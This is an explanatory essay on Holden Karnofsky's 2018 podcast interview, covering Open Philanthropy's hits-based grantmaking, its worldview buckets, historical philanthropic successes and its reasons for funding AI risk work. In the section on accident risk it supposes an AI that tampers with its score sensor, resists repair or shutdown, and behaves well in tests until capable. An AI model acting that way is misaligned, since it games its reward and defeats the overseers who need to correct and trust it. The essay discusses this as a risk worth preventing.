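# Holden Karnofsky's 2018 80,000 Hours interview on hits-based giving and AI risk funding

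## What is the interview, and how did Open Philanthropy give money away in 2018?

Episode 21 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who in 2018 was Executive Director of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco. The interviewer was Rob Wiblin, Director of Research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. The recording is well over two hours long and came out with a transcript on 27 February 2018 as Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018).

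Open Philanthropy was hiring, which was the occasion for the interview and is mentioned in its title. The foundation had about 20 staff and gave away between $100 million and $200 million a year. It wanted to hire generalist research analysts, three specialists on AI, a lawyer and some operations staff. Karnofsky guessed that three to six analysts would stay for the long term. He had hired five research staff by December, as he reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

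Wiblin told listeners at the start that Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy advised on, was 80,000 Hours' largest funder, but that he did not think this had changed the interview. Still, the episode is partly a job advertisement that a grantee made for its funder. 80,000 Hours later reissued the recording as the first episode of *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*, under the title *Holden Karnofsky on times philanthropy transformed the world*. Karnofsky helped shape effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

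Most of the conversation is about how a foundation should choose what to fund, with long stretches on the history of philanthropy, AI, and when to disagree with experts. It ends with a survey Karnofsky ran for fun, asking people online to rate descriptions of utopias. None of the descriptions scored well, though those that stressed freedom did best. Single traits, such as nobody going hungry, were popular.

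### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld worked at a hedge fund and wanted to give to charity. They tried to find out which of clean water, sanitation and malaria nets would help the most people in Africa for the least money. They couldn't find the answer in charity ratings, foundations told them little, and some charities resented the question. So they left the hedge fund, raised money from former colleagues and founded GiveWell, which researches charities and publishes its reasoning in detail. By 2018 donors were giving about $100 million a year to the charities GiveWell recommended.

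A few years in, the two founders met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna and Moskovitz had the same problem on a larger scale, because they wanted to give away billions of dollars within their lifetimes. Tuna later told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they partnered with GiveWell instead of hiring their own staff at Good Ventures. The joint project began as GiveWell Labs, grew into Open Philanthropy, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

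Karnofsky tells Wiblin that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy have, in some ways, "opposite philosophies". GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, where it can explain the whole case online. Open Philanthropy looks for risky projects, often with very long time horizons, that no other funder can support. An outsider might need a great deal of discussion and background knowledge to see why such a project is worth funding, and some of the reasons may never be written down. Karnofsky says this approach makes Open Philanthropy's work less thorough than GiveWell's and harder for anyone to analyse and check.

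The opposition was less complete in the accounts than in the conversation. Open Philanthropy ran no global health programme of its own, because it doubted that it could beat GiveWell's recommendations there, but it did advise Good Ventures to follow them. These are the approximate sums it recommended in 2017, from Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*:

| Area | Recommended in 2017 |
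|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | $40 million |
| Scientific research | over $30 million |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | $20 million |
| Biosecurity and pandemics | $15 million |
| Other catastrophic risks, mostly climate | $9 million |
| Effective altruism organisations | $7.5 million |
| GiveWell's charities | $90 million |

Without the last row, the total is a little over $140 million, which fits the range Karnofsky gave Wiblin. Giving on this scale was new. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that the comparable total for 2015 was under $20 million.

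### How a grant got made

Karnofsky advises a new billionaire to go slowly when choosing causes and hiring people. Experienced foundations often tell newcomers to start with whatever they feel passionate about. He thinks this is a mistake, because the choice of cause may account for almost all of the difference in how much good a donor does, and because causes that easily move people already have funding.

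Open Philanthropy spent a couple of years on that choice, judging causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much a success would matter and to how many. Neglectedness is how little others are doing; in Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2018), Karnofsky said he would rather be one of a field's only funders. Tractability is how realistic a success is. Criminal justice reform did well on tractability because states and localities control most criminal justice policy and both American parties have reasons to want fewer prisoners. Staff listed, for instance, every global catastrophe they had heard of, from asteroids to geomagnetic storms, then talked to a few experts and read a few papers on each. They rated the causes in spreadsheets and looked harder at the ones that stood out. Karnofsky calls the method systematic but not very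 quantitative.

Hiring then narrowed the list, since a cause tended not to grow without a suitable program officer to lead it, such as Chloe Cockburn for criminal justice or Lewis Bollard for farm animals. Karnofsky distrusted job interviews and preferred to give candidates real work. He wanted people who were respected by others in the field, could explain their arguments step by step, and knew more than one part of the field. A specialist in persuading people to go vegan, for example, might fund only that and overlook campaigns that press companies to treat hens better.

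The program officer finds a promising grant, often through contacts. Helen Toner, who managed the process, described the next steps in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. The officer first collects the basics, such as the sum, the purpose, the risks and the other possible funders. The officer then asks senior staff for permission to express "strong interest", so that an applicant does not spend weeks on a proposal that nobody at Open Philanthropy wants. After settling the details, the officer writes up the case for the grant, which many funders leave to the applicant. The officer has to explain what is special about the grant and how anyone will know whether it is working, make predictions with probabilities attached, and give the best case against the grant. Karnofsky and Tuna read the write-up and decide whether to approve the grant. If they do, the terms and the payment follow.

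Open Philanthropy deliberately kept the number of approvers to two, which is few for such sums. Karnofsky's hits-based giving accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes, and every extra person with a veto makes an odd but brilliant idea less likely to be funded. But he did not fully trust his own hiring, and most of his program officers were new to philanthropy. As a compromise, Open Philanthropy used the 50/40/10 rule, which sorts each officer's grants by how much the approvers agree with them.

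If the roughly $20 million that went to criminal justice reform in 2017 were one officer's portfolio, at least half, or $10 million, would have to go to grants whose case had convinced the approvers, so that Karnofsky could defend them himself. Up to 40%, or $8 million, could go to "okay" grants, which the approvers are not persuaded by but can imagine agreeing with if they knew more. The last 10%, or $2 million, would be discretionary. The officer would send a short email, and the grant would go through after 24 hours unless someone saw a serious danger in it.

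Up to half of the money could therefore go to projects that Open Philanthropy's leaders did not fully believe in. The rule limits how much disagreement the organisation allows, but it does not measure whether allowing it leads to better grants. Open Philanthropy could check after some years whether the "okay" and discretionary grants had done better or worse than the ones Karnofsky could defend. He mentions no such comparison in the interview, though most of the grants were only a year or two old at the time.

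### The last dollar

An approver also needs to know what else the money could do. Open Philanthropy addressed this by comparing a grant with the "last dollar" it would spend. If it turned down a $100,000 grant, it would have $100,000 more to spend at the very end. So a grant was worth making if it would do more good than that last $100,000.

For a while this gave usable guidance. A grant had to beat GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households and could absorb almost any amount. By the end of 2016 that benchmark looked too low, and Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, gave a rough calculation to show why. He supposed that there were four independent ways in which the foundation might later discover something five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴,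 or about 34%. Even if the foundation's last dollar achieved nothing in every other case, its expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability) would be 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7 times that of a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities today. He offered this as an illustration and called his view unstable. The view was also of little help with any particular grant, because so much now depended on questions he could not answer.

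Karnofsky gives Wiblin an example in which $1,000 can help either one person or 1,000 chickens, helping each by the same amount. If a chicken counts for 10% of a person, the chicken grant does 100 times as much good. If chickens count for nothing, it does none. The two grants do equal good if a chicken counts for a thousandth of a person, and nobody knows whether the true value is higher or lower. People who do not exist yet raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, since there may be vastly more of them than people alive today. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, held at EA Global later that year, he remarked that whichever number you choose for them dominates the whole model.

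In a January 2018 post that Wiblin had read, Open Philanthropy explained why it would not resolve its moral uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose you think it equally likely that a chicken counts for 1% of a person and that it counts for nothing. On average a chicken counts for 0.5% of a person, so 1,000 chickens are worth five people and outweigh one person. But if you measure in chickens instead, a person is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. The average is then also astronomical, so one person outweighs the 1,000 chickens. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in their unit, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear principle for choosing between them.

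The foundation also had practical reasons not to average. Averaging would probably push all the money into one small field, and the foundation would lose the chance to learn from several kinds of work or to be useful to other donors. It might also mean refusing an extraordinary opportunity to cure a human disease because the same money would do somewhat more for hens.

Open Philanthropy decided to divide its capital between worldviews. A worldview is a set of moral and factual assumptions, highly debatable and perhaps impossible to settle, that favours one kind of giving. The three main worldviews prioritise the long-term future, people alive now, and animals alive now, respectively. Each would get its own share of the money and its own last dollar. Open Philanthropy expected at least half of the total to go to the long-term future, and about a tenth to straightforward charity like GiveWell's.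 Tuna and Moskovitz would have the final say.

Wiblin objects that the buckets are arbitrary. One could just as well separate the people of the 22nd century from those of the 23rd, or divide living people by country, and anyone who starts with three categories will tend to give each a third. Karnofsky largely concedes this. He says that "worldview" is a fuzzy idea and that he has no objective way to draw the lines, so he draws them where he feels torn. He does not feel torn between the 25th century and the 26th, but part of him accepts the arithmetic about chickens and part of him finds it silly. He admits that he starts from an even split and then adjusts it, for instance by asking how likely he would be to end up a long-termist if he could reflect for a very long time. That might turn 50/50 into 70/30 or 80/20.

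This reply is honest, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Splitting the money evenly between the future and the present, then splitting the present's half evenly between people and animals, gives people alive now a quarter. Splitting it evenly three ways gives them a third. On a billion dollars, the difference is about $83 million, and it comes from how the categories are grouped. The corrections might shrink the gap. Open Philanthropy called an even split "blunt and unprincipled" and used it as a starting point.

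### Who tells a funder the truth?

Karnofsky's biggest worry about program officers is that almost everyone who advises them wants their money, or may want it one day. He repeats a joke that people who become philanthropists never tell a bad joke again, because everybody laughs. A funder who is making a mistake may never hear about it. He therefore thinks one of the worst things a program officer can be is someone others are afraid to criticise.

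The problem is worse for Open Philanthropy than for GiveWell because GiveWell can rely on published studies, while Open Philanthropy's program officers rely on what people in the field say privately about who is good at their job. People will say this only to someone they trust, so Karnofsky encourages officers to go to dinner with them and build friendships. But the same officers must later judge their friends' work and perhaps end their funding. When Wiblin asks whether these two roles conflict, Karnofsky agrees that there is "a huge tension", compares it to a manager's position, and says he wishes he had more to offer on how to handle it. At the time, 80,000 Hours was in the same position as those friends, because Good Ventures was its largest funder.

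## Why would a foundation fund projects that will probably fail?

Karnofsky got much of his taste for risk from studying the history of philanthropy. He read a casebook that describes a hundred philanthropic successes in about two pages each, and Open Philanthropy then paid historians to check some of the more interesting ones. The size of the biggest successes surprised him. He tells Wiblin that he could fail many times and still feel good about his philanthropy if one grant succeeded on that scale.

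### Three large bets

In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation paid a team of agricultural scientists, including Norman Borlaug, to breed better crops for poor countries. They began in Mexico and later adapted the crops to other climates. Karnofsky says in Wiblin and Harris that India was in the middle of a famine and went from importing wheat to exporting it. This was the Green Revolution, and he mentions estimates that it prevented a billion deaths from starvation. He doubts a government would have paid for it, because governments tend to fund what is already socially accepted, and poverty abroad was not yet a priority.

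That is only partly right. According to The Week's *Norman Borlaug*, the Rockefeller Foundation assembled its team at the request of the Mexican government, after the disease stem rust devastated the country's wheat. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, attributes almost all of the Green Revolution's funding to private charities and developing countries. So at least one government saw the need, and Rockefeller supplied money and expertise that rich countries' governments apparently did not.

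The figure of a billion lives saved is less well supported. The Mackinac Center takes it from a 1999 estimate in the *Atlantic Monthly*. Econlib (2014), an economics site, considers it an exaggeration, and IATP, an institute that campaigns on farming and trade, calls even the claim of millions of lives unscientific. The historian Nick Cullather is more sceptical about giving Borlaug all the credit than about the number. In *Norman Borlaug's Complicated Legacy* (2009), he writes that Borlaug never disputed "hundreds of millions" but knew that no single scientist could claim it all.

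None of these figures measures what the foundation's money changed, which depends on how much later the crops would have come without it. But Karnofsky's argument can hold even if the foundation deserves little of the credit. If the crops saved 100 million people and the foundation deserves 1% of the credit, its share is a million lives. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. At that price, saving a million lives would cost $5 billion.

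The contraceptive pill is a clearer example. Margaret Sanger, a birth control campaigner, knew of a scientist, Gregory Pincus, whose research on rabbits might lead to a way for women to control their fertility. She took the idea to Katharine McCormick, a biologist and women's rights activist, who gave $40,000 for the research and kept funding it for years. Jonathan Eig, whose book *The Birth of the Pill* is Karnofsky's source, credits McCormick as the only funder of the crucial early work. Birth control was so controversial that the makers first sold the pill for another purpose, with a warning that it might prevent pregnancy. Karnofsky says the warning in effect served as the advertisement. He thinks the controversy kept governments and other funders away. Without McCormick, someone might still have developed a pill, but probably later, and the delay would have mattered to many women.

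The conservative legal movement is the hardest example to judge. The political scientist Steven Teles argues in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* that conservative donors spent heavily on long-term goals with no way of predicting success. He says they changed how the American legal profession works and raised the intellectual standing of conservatism. A government could hardly have funded one side of that argument. Karnofsky tells Wiblin that some people think the result is amazing and others think it is terrible. He chose his examples for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good, and a funder who uses only that test may also support projects that do great harm.

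### The arithmetic of long shots

Karnofsky explained his reasoning in the 2016 Open Philanthropy essay *Hits-based giving*, which compares two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. Karnofsky regards them as equally promising, so he has no preference for risk itself.

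History is one reason Karnofsky expects the best opportunities to be risky. Another is that philanthropists have an advantage in funding long shots. They have less money than governments or investors, but they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, already fund long shots because a few enormous successes pay for all the companies that fail.

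The comparison with venture capital has limits. Investors eventually learn whether a company made money, but a foundation may never learn whether its grant prevented a pandemic. A bad grant can also do harm far beyond the money spent, while investors usually can't lose more than what they put in.

Karnofsky describes to Wiblin a portfolio of ten such grants, with "nine miserable failures" and one success that justifies all ten. One success in ten is the average result, but a funder can't count on it. If each grant independently has a 10% chance of success, the chances are about 35% (0.9¹⁰) that all ten fail, 39% that exactly one succeeds, and 26% that two or more succeed. Grants that rest on the same mistaken assumption aren't independent and can all fail together.

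Much more depends on whether the 10% is right. If the true chance is 2%, the risky grant prevents 100 deaths in expectation, a fifth of what the safe grant does. A success would have to prevent 25,000 deaths to make up the difference. The funder might also take a long time to notice the error:

| Independent grants | Chance that all fail, at 10% each | Chance that all fail, at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
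| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 22 | 10% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that anything is wrong, because they are only a little over twice as likely at the bad odds as at the good ones. Fifty in a row would be strong evidence, but Karnofsky expects a grant's effects to take five to twenty years to show, and by then a program officer may have made hundreds more grants.

### The rules he dropped and the ones he kept

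Karnofsky judges a rule for choosing grants by asking whether it would have excluded something like the Green Revolution. He does not require strong evidence, because producing it takes money and sustained effort, so an idea that already has strong evidence is probably not neglected. Without that evidence, he also can't expect a high chance of success. He wants to know what experts think and would worry if no experienced person agreed with him, but he doesn't defer to them, because a grant's big success might be a change in expert opinion.

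Karnofsky also gave up on fully justifying each grant in writing. He feared that staff would avoid grants if they expected the case to be too complicated to summarise for the public. So Open Philanthropy had other staff produce the public write-up after the approvers accepted the basic idea.

The most worrying of his exceptions concerns conflicts of interest. Karnofsky wrote that he shared a house with friends who had similar interests. If he barred his friends from advising him or seeking grants, he would lose some of the people whose opinions he valued most. And if a few projects do most of the good, missing one of them means losing a large share of that good. Staff still had to tell the decision-makers about relevant connections, look for the best counter-arguments, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the grantee. But in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about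 personal relationships with the organisations it funded.

His reasoning works if friendship only adds random error to staff's judgements. But if it leads staff to overestimate their friends' chances of success, a grant they think has a 10% chance of succeeding may have only a 2% chance.

Karnofsky also wants staff to know a cause deeply or trust someone who does, because a project that nobody else supports may lack support for a good reason. They should consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and hesitate to fund projects that would suit another funder. He wants them to be open about their doubts and to follow ordinary ethics, since he thinks people convinced of their own unusual ideas have done great harm by abandoning it.

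Karnofsky accepts that outsiders will often think the foundation overconfident and underinformed, and that they may sometimes be right. A brilliant unpopular bet can look much like a foolish one until the results come in, so it would be very useful to know how often unpopular bets succeed.

### Has anyone counted the failures?

Karnofsky calls the historical cases "cherry-picked". A collection of successes can show how large a success can be, but it leaves out the failed grants. In a footnote to the 2016 essay, he concedes that there may be survivorship bias, the error of judging from successes because the failures are less visible, but says he did not draw his examples from a huge range of possibilities. He thinks that even before their famous gifts, these donors would probably have been on fairly short lists of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues.

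This helps a little, because if McCormick was one of ten well-known donors interested in birth control, she was not one lucky winner among thousands. But Karnofsky chose issues where something enormous had already happened. If there were a hundred other issues, each with ten prominent donors, where the money achieved little, those thousand donors should be counted too, and so should the Rockefeller Foundation's other grants. Karnofsky knew that the success rate mattered. In an earlier Open Philanthropy post, *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, he had asked how often philanthropists succeed in changing policy, and whether that is often enough for a good return.

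In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Wildeford (2016) argued that a hits-based funder with poor selection might as well give at random, and that the famous stories from venture capital might suffer from survivorship bias. He offered $1,500 to anyone who could find out whether hits-based giving works. He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest hits, and dividing it by their total spending. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly's cash grants, he would be "pretty convinced".

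By March 2017 the fee was $2,000 and a volunteer had taken on a more detailed version. It would have compared 40 grants from ten large foreign-aid funders, five leaning towards hits and five towards proven programmes. The judges would have ranked the grants without knowing who made them. In August Wildeford reported that the project was not feasible, because most of the big foundations had no public digital record of their grants and the rest typically had none from before 2000. Nobody seems to have completed such a count since.

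Open Philanthropy first assumed that it would publish an in-depth review of how each grant performed, but it later changed its approach, according to Davis (2018), a member of its staff. Such reviews could have made it easier to count how many of its grants succeeded. Open Philanthropy does check its forecasts. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of a staff member who is 70% confident that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. But someone who predicts one-year milestones well may still be unable to tell a 10% chance of an enormous success from a 2% chance.

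### Karnofsky against rough estimates

Five years before the essay, Karnofsky had criticised careless expected-value estimates at length in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to people who multiply several rough guesses together and act on the answer. Some of them argued that a programme was so valuable that a charity would be an excellent choice even with a 75% chance of failure. Others argued that saving humanity from extinction was worth so much that any imaginable chance of success was enough.

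Karnofsky's remedy was to pull a rough estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With the same formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, and the one with 200 would score about 4.70.

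Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky used a more general formula, which Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out for GiveWell. Suppose experience leads you to expect an action to be worth 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a grant is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. The formula weights each number by one over the square of its standard deviation, so the prior expectation gets a weight of 1 and the estimate gets a weight of 1/X². The adjusted value is X / (X² + 1), so an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. If the error on the estimate of 10 had a standard deviation of only 1, the adjusted value would be 5.

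This is a problem for Karnofsky's 2016 suggestion to use the value of a project's best plausible case as a rough guide to its importance. The adjustment would shrink that kind of estimate the most, unless someone had good reason to trust it. His emphasis on deep knowledge partly answers the problem, because a program officer who has spent years in a field should make smaller errors than a donor relying on a spreadsheet, but he does not show how much smaller.

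The formula is also too harsh because it assumes a bell curve, on which a result ten standard deviations above the average almost never happens. The Green Revolution is a reason to doubt that the results of philanthropy follow a bell curve. Even a cherry-picked success is evidence that enormous successes exist, though not that they are common, and a funder who accepts this should discount large claims less steeply.

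Picking the most promising of many projects inflates their estimated odds further. Suppose an officer considers a hundred projects, each with a true 2% chance of success, and guesses too high for some and too low for others. The ten with the highest guesses might all look like 10% bets, even if the guesses are right on average. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) examines this problem, known as the optimizer's curse, in philanthropy and finds it in informal judgements as well as formal calculations.

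Coefficient Giving has since moved some way back towards Karnofsky's 2011 position. *Hits-Based Giving*, which replaced the 2016 essay, keeps the example of 500 deaths. But the foundation now adds that it suspects its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and that this can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper. It also refuses to fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like. It still credits the Green Revolution with saving roughly a billion people, but the polio vaccine has replaced the conservative legal movement in its list of examples.

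### Results outside AI

When Wiblin asked in 2018 about Open Philanthropy's wins, Karnofsky thought it was too early to demand hits, but he offered a few early signs of success. He was most confident about farm animals. Keeping hens out of cages adds a few cents to the cost of a dozen eggs, and soon after Open Philanthropy began funding campaigns for it, many American fast-food companies and grocers pledged to go cage-free. By Wildeford's count, the foundation had spent about $7.2 million on these campaigns by late 2016. Karnofsky admitted that the campaigners already had momentum and that he couldn't say exactly how much difference the money had made. He also claimed some credit for a bipartisan bill in Illinois that he expected to reduce imprisonment.

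Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019) reviewed the foundation's grants for American policy and scientific research. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, many of these grants ran a substantial risk of doing less good per dollar than GiveWell's top charities. The grants had produced fewer hits than the foundation expected, while the estimates for GiveWell's charities had gone up.

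Land-use reform was one of the causes in that review, and Coefficient Giving now counts it as a hit. The foundation was the first major funder of the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which wants cities to allow more housing. One early grant let Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who volunteered for the movement, work on it full-time. He later founded California YIMBY, which helped to pass SB 79, a 2025 law allowing blocks of flats near frequent public transport. New York City has also passed its largest zoning reform in 60 years. Berger expects the reforms to make room for hundreds of thousands of homes, but he writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that most of the work lies ahead. The campaigners have succeeded in changing the law, though the effect on rents will take longer to see.

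Coefficient Giving gives David Baker's protein design laboratory at the University of Washington, which it began to support on a large scale in 2017, as its scientific example. Baker wanted to use machine learning, then unproven in his field, and had trouble getting sustained funding from the usual sources. His laboratory later built tools that protein designers now use widely, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He was already a leader in the field, so it is hard to say how much difference the grant made.

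The campaigns for hens have the largest reported results. Coefficient Giving reports cage-free commitments from over 2,700 companies and better lives for more than 250 million birds a year. This looks like the foundation's strongest example of a hit outside AI, since the early grants were small, few other funders were interested, and the change is large and easy to describe.

The foundation lists disappointments too. In 2018 Karnofsky's example of ambitious science was gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and might help eradicate malaria. The foundation's gene drive grants have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 the foundation funded advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but the US government never authorised most of the proposed spending. Many of the foundation's science projects finished without materially advancing their fields,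 and others stalled.

Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself from more than 6,000 grants. It does not report a failure rate or an estimate of what the whole portfolio achieved per dollar, so its list has the same weakness as the casebook that first impressed Karnofsky.

The foundation's safer grants saved the lives it can count most directly. GiveWell estimates that the foundation's grants for well-tested health programmes, such as malaria prevention, have saved 100,000 people. Berger once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but now thinks a funder can find excellent ones anywhere in between. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and it has since raised that to $1 billion as a one-off increase.

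## Why did Open Philanthropy decide to fund work on AI risk?

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave more money to AI than to any other cause it ran itself, yet Karnofsky had little to report when Wiblin asked about wins. He said he was happy if more people were doing AI safety research than before, especially with the foundation's money, but he called this an intermediate result. Nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented, so the case for the programme depends mostly on argument. Karnofsky made that argument in 2016, when he announced that AI would get more of his senior staff's time that year than any other cause.

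### What would count as transformative AI?

Karnofsky starts by asking which events in history mattered most, and whether a given cause could produce anything comparable. He thinks most causes couldn't, but AI might, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions came largely from technologies that people invented, and computers might one day invent new ones faster.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky calls AI "transformative" if it brings about a change at least as large as one of those revolutions. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he adds three more concrete tests. AI has to pass only one of them:

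- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop a technology that people come to see as the main cause of such a change.
- AI systems can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of its wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main cause of such a change.

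This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. An AI that was good only at reading papers, forming hypotheses and designing experiments might be transformative, even if it wasn't conscious. The jobs test is the only one that AI could clearly pass before employers adopt it, since the test depends on what AI can do and at what price. The other two tests depend on how people judge the change afterwards.

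Karnofsky points out that two such revolutions have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. This shows that they are possible, but the historical rates are too low to support his 10% estimate on their own. Two in 10,000 years is a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period, and one in 300 years is about 7%. He argues that each revolution sped up innovation and so made another more likely. Still, most of the case has to come from evidence about AI itself.

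### Where did the 10% come from?

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a very thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Without this belief, he would probably still have funded work on AI risk, but he would not have given it such a high priority.

Karnofsky first looked at surveys of experts. In the most useful one, Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky gave these answers little weight because he thought people had made them up on the spot. The dates might be too early because the researchers who replied were unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late because they had overlooked how fast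 money and people were entering the field. Comparing computers with the human brain did not help much either, because computers might already have had the brain's processing power, but nobody knew how to make them use it as well.

Karnofsky relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were early-career AI researchers and, as he disclosed, close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They and three other young researchers drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. Karnofsky wanted to know whether AI would need a separate insight for every skill or whether a few general methods would be enough.

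Recent progress made the second possibility look realistic. Deep learning, a general method for finding patterns in data, had cut the error rate in a well-known image recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. It had also helped AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four of five games. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. The list of open problems did not look especially long, and its writers' views suggested a chance of 10% or more.

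The six researchers wrote their document together, so they don't count as six independent sources, and Karnofsky chose the core group from his friends. He admitted that they were not a representative sample, and he wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he might be in an "echo chamber". To check, the foundation asked 35 other AI researchers to talk, and 25 did. It found fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few well-known researchers it suspected were sceptical declined. Most of the 25 had not thought much about the risks.

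Readers couldn't check the estimate either, because the list was unpublished and the conversations were confidential. Karnofsky therefore did not expect his essay to convince many outsiders. He wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the chance and that trying might be futile, but also that he knew of no solid justification for going below 10%. A sceptic could say the same of going as high as 10%. His better defence is that he would have lowered his estimate if the advisers had found a long list of unrelated problems or had given lower odds themselves.

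### Misuse and accidents

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, for example by improving medical diagnosis and speeding up science. But he saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe.

Karnofsky calls one of these risks misuse risk. If AI could speed up science, whoever had it first might gain enormous power. He says AlphaGo went from being unable to beat any professional to easily beating all of them within months. If something similar happened in science, a few countries might suddenly be far ahead of the rest, as at the start of the Cold War. A government or a terrorist group might then use the new technologies to do great and perhaps permanent harm.

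The other is accident risk, in which an AI system pursues a badly specified goal. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that learns to play video games by maximising its score. A more capable version with access to the real world might discover that it could get the maximum score by tampering with the sensor that reports it. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching it off. This would solve the problem its designers had set, but not the one they had in mind. The system might behave well in every test, because it would find the trick only once it was capable enough and had seen enough of the world.

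Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. But he thought companies or countries racing each other might take too few. He was less inclined to work on unemployment caused by AI, because it would probably come gradually, do less extreme harm and attract more attention from others.

### How does a 10% chance fit hits-based giving?

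A hits-based funder can care about a chance of "10% in the next 20 years" because the result could be as large as the Green Revolution. Karnofsky tells Wiblin that many people would hear that number and say "who cares".

But 10% is only the chance that transformative AI arrives in time. To prevent a catastrophe, the grants also have to stop one that AI would otherwise cause. If the chance that AI would cause one and the chance that the grants would stop it are also 10% each, the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. That is a hundredth of the chance in Karnofsky's standard example of a risky grant.

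The bet can still be good if the stakes are high enough. At $5,000 per life, the $40 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI work in 2017 could have saved about 8,000 lives through health programmes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight million people would save as many lives on average. At one in a million, the catastrophe would have to kill eight billion, roughly everyone alive. So the grants can be justified even if they will probably fail, but someone has to show that the odds are much better than one in a million, unless future generations count as well.

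Karnofsky still rejected the argument that any chance of saving humanity is enough to justify funding, but he thought his case for AI was different because he had investigated the 10% estimate and could distinguish it from lower odds. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. This is a reasonable defence of the 10%, but he put no numbers on the other two chances.

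Karnofsky discussed what a funder could add. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier survey with the same title as his essay, lists very few other sources of funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, each spent about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, but by 2016 he was focusing on the AI laboratory OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2017 were 20 times the two institutes' combined budgets.

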